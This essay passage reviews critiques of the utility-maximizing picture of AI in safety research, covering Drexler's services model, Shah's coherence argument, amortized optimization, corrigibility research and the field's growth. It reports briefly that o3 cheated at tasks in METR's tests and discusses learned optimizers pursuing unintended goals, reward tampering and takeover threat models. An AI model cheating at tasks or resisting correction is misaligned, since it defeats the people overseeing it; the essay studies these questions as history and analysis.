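A definition of intelligence can be clear and still describe the wrong kind of AI. Legg and Hutter's agent maximizes reward, Yudkowsky's process steers toward what it prefers, and the paperclip maximizer never gives up its one goal. Some critics think these descriptions led researchers to prepare for a kind of AI that nobody was going to build.

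Karnofsky's Google Maps proposal was an early version of this criticism. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a fuller alternative in his 2019 report on "Comprehensive AI Services". As Hubinger and colleagues describe it, general-purpose learning systems would produce services, which would produce more services, until one performed a specific final task. People would take part at many stages and could intervene at each. The whole system could have superintelligent abilities without containing a single agent that pursued goals in the world.

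Hubinger and colleagues answered that this would not remove their problem, because any service in the chain might turn out to be an optimizer with its own objective, whether it did the final task or built other services. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks services are safe by nature, but it doesn't show that such optimizers are likely, and they admitted that the conditions that produce them were "very poorly understood".

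In late 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah criticized a common, more abstract argument for the picture, which held that a sufficiently advanced agent must act as if it were maximizing a utility function. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, someone could keep trading it around the circle, charging a small fee each time, until it had nothing left. An intelligent agent would avoid this, so its preferences would be consistent, and mathematicians have proved that an agent with suitably consistent preferences maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

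Shah accepted the theorem but denied that it shows an agent has goals in the usual sense. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to all others. Since such a function exists for any behavior, the theorem doesn't rule out any machine. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about bottle caps, which are very good at the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

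The paperclip maker follows only if we also assume that the machine's utility function concerns some fairly simple feature of the world. Training might produce such functions, because people reward systems for results in the world, but nobody can derive that from the meaning of "intelligent" or "rational". Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network that searches would have a coherent objective, and said in a footnote that further work would probably have to examine this assumption.

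Language models gave the critics a better example than twitching robots. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" distinguishes two ways of producing a good answer. A direct optimizer compares possible answers when asked and picks the best by some standard. An amortized optimizer only applies a function it has already learned, and need not be maximizing anything at the time. A chess program that searches through moves is close to the first kind, and a language model that writes the next word is close to the second. The essay treats the two as ends of a spectrum and puts people somewhere in between.

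Some systems have since moved from the amortized end of the spectrum toward the middle. The ARC systems of 2026 that write and test programs, for example, search while working on a task, using a language model to generate candidates.

Tallinn's third case has held up well. He warned in 2011 that a program that only answers questions would not stay that way, because somebody could connect it to a simple loop that acts on the answers. Developers have done this with language models and sell the results as agents. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that no reasonable person would be tempted to do this. He had better support for his other expectation, that people would get advice from AI long before AI took over anything.

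Karnofsky also thought that nobody could build a program better than people at writing AGI code without first understanding and formalizing general intelligence. Developers have since trained models that write much of the code for AI research, and they still have no agreed formal account of intelligence. His mistake matters to the whole debate because it implied that the right definition had to come first.

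Drexler has not changed his mind about the field. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025) asked forum readers its title question that October, though it said the founders had done "a pretty good job overall". Answering the same question, Drexler accused AI safety research of "unconditional anthropomorphism", meaning the assumption that any capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Animals descend from creatures that each had a single viewpoint and had to survive to reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry, so Drexler thinks researchers treated a merely possible resemblance as inevitable.

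Evolution gives no reason to expect an AI to want to survive, but Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence relies on a system's goals, not on its evolutionary history. The argument is weakest in assuming that the systems people build have lasting goals, which today's agents mostly don't. A system without lasting goals can still be dangerous if it pursues a single task too literally or cheats at it, as o3 did in METR's tests.

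In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind arguments about existential risk and concluded that such speculation gets in the way of regulating the harms AI causes now. They want attention to move from the worst possible outcome to how people and institutions use AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise says that AI safety's focus on technology pushed aside complex social effects. These are criticisms of priorities, and they would apply even if the maximizer were an accurate picture of AI.

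There is some direct evidence that work was misdirected. Hubinger and colleagues observe that research on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, had concentrated on finding a utility function that would make a rational agent corrigible. They add that even a perfect function might not help, because a system trained on it could learn to pursue something else. Developers can't write a utility function directly into a trained network. Some of the research may still be useful for choosing what to reward, but it assumed a design that developers did not adopt.

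The field never fully accepted this picture, however. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how they expected human-level AI to develop and what might go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and found the field split on many important questions. Seventeen people are too few to show reliably how common each view was, but their answers show that the community Ahmed and colleagues describe did not all think alike.

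### Influence and coincidence

Alignment research grew slowly until the mid-2010s, and arguments about definitions were only one of several things that might have held it back. Very few people worked on the problem. In 2011 Tallinn knew of two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted. There were also no systems capable enough for experiments like those METR later ran on o3.

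Money is a less certain cause. Tallinn thought the Singularity Institute had enough for its existing work, but he also wanted it to work out how it would use more. Ahmed and colleagues describe how much difference large sums could make later. In 2022, a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many organizations and projects in the community. The community outlasted his bankruptcy that year.

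The timing suggests that defining intelligence was not the main obstacle. *Studying People to Study AI* places the formal beginnings of AI safety and AI ethics in the mid-2010s, when people were starting to use AI systems in practice. The field grew then without an agreed definition of "intelligence", and there still isn't one. Arguments about words could still have slowed it earlier or driven away particular people.

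The same caution applies to the benefits. A citation shows that researchers knew about an earlier idea and thought it relevant, but they might have reached the same result without it. For example, in their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for stimulation and forgot to eat. They also cite Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who studied machines that rewrite their own code. Engineers training game-playing programs would have run into problems with rewards sooner or later, even if no mailing list had discussed superintelligence.

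There is stronger evidence that the forum debates influenced work on inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues took a question from those debates, cited earlier attempts to answer it and explained what they were changing. They replaced the forums' term for a harmful learned optimizer, "optimization daemon", because it came from discussions of people and evolution and made the optimizer sound too human. Without the forum debates, someone might still have noticed that a trained network can pursue the wrong goal, but probably not in the same terms or as early as 2019.

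The archives lack much of the evidence that would settle the question. They contain only what people posted, and Ahmed and colleagues' study covers people who stayed. A graduate student who read a thread in 2007 and decided the subject wasn't serious left no message, and neither did one who changed her mind and took up the problem ten years later. Historians could interview researchers who were active at the time, including those who never joined the field, and ask what they had read and why it did or didn't persuade them. They would have to allow for the effect of hindsight on people's memories, since people now know how AI turned out.
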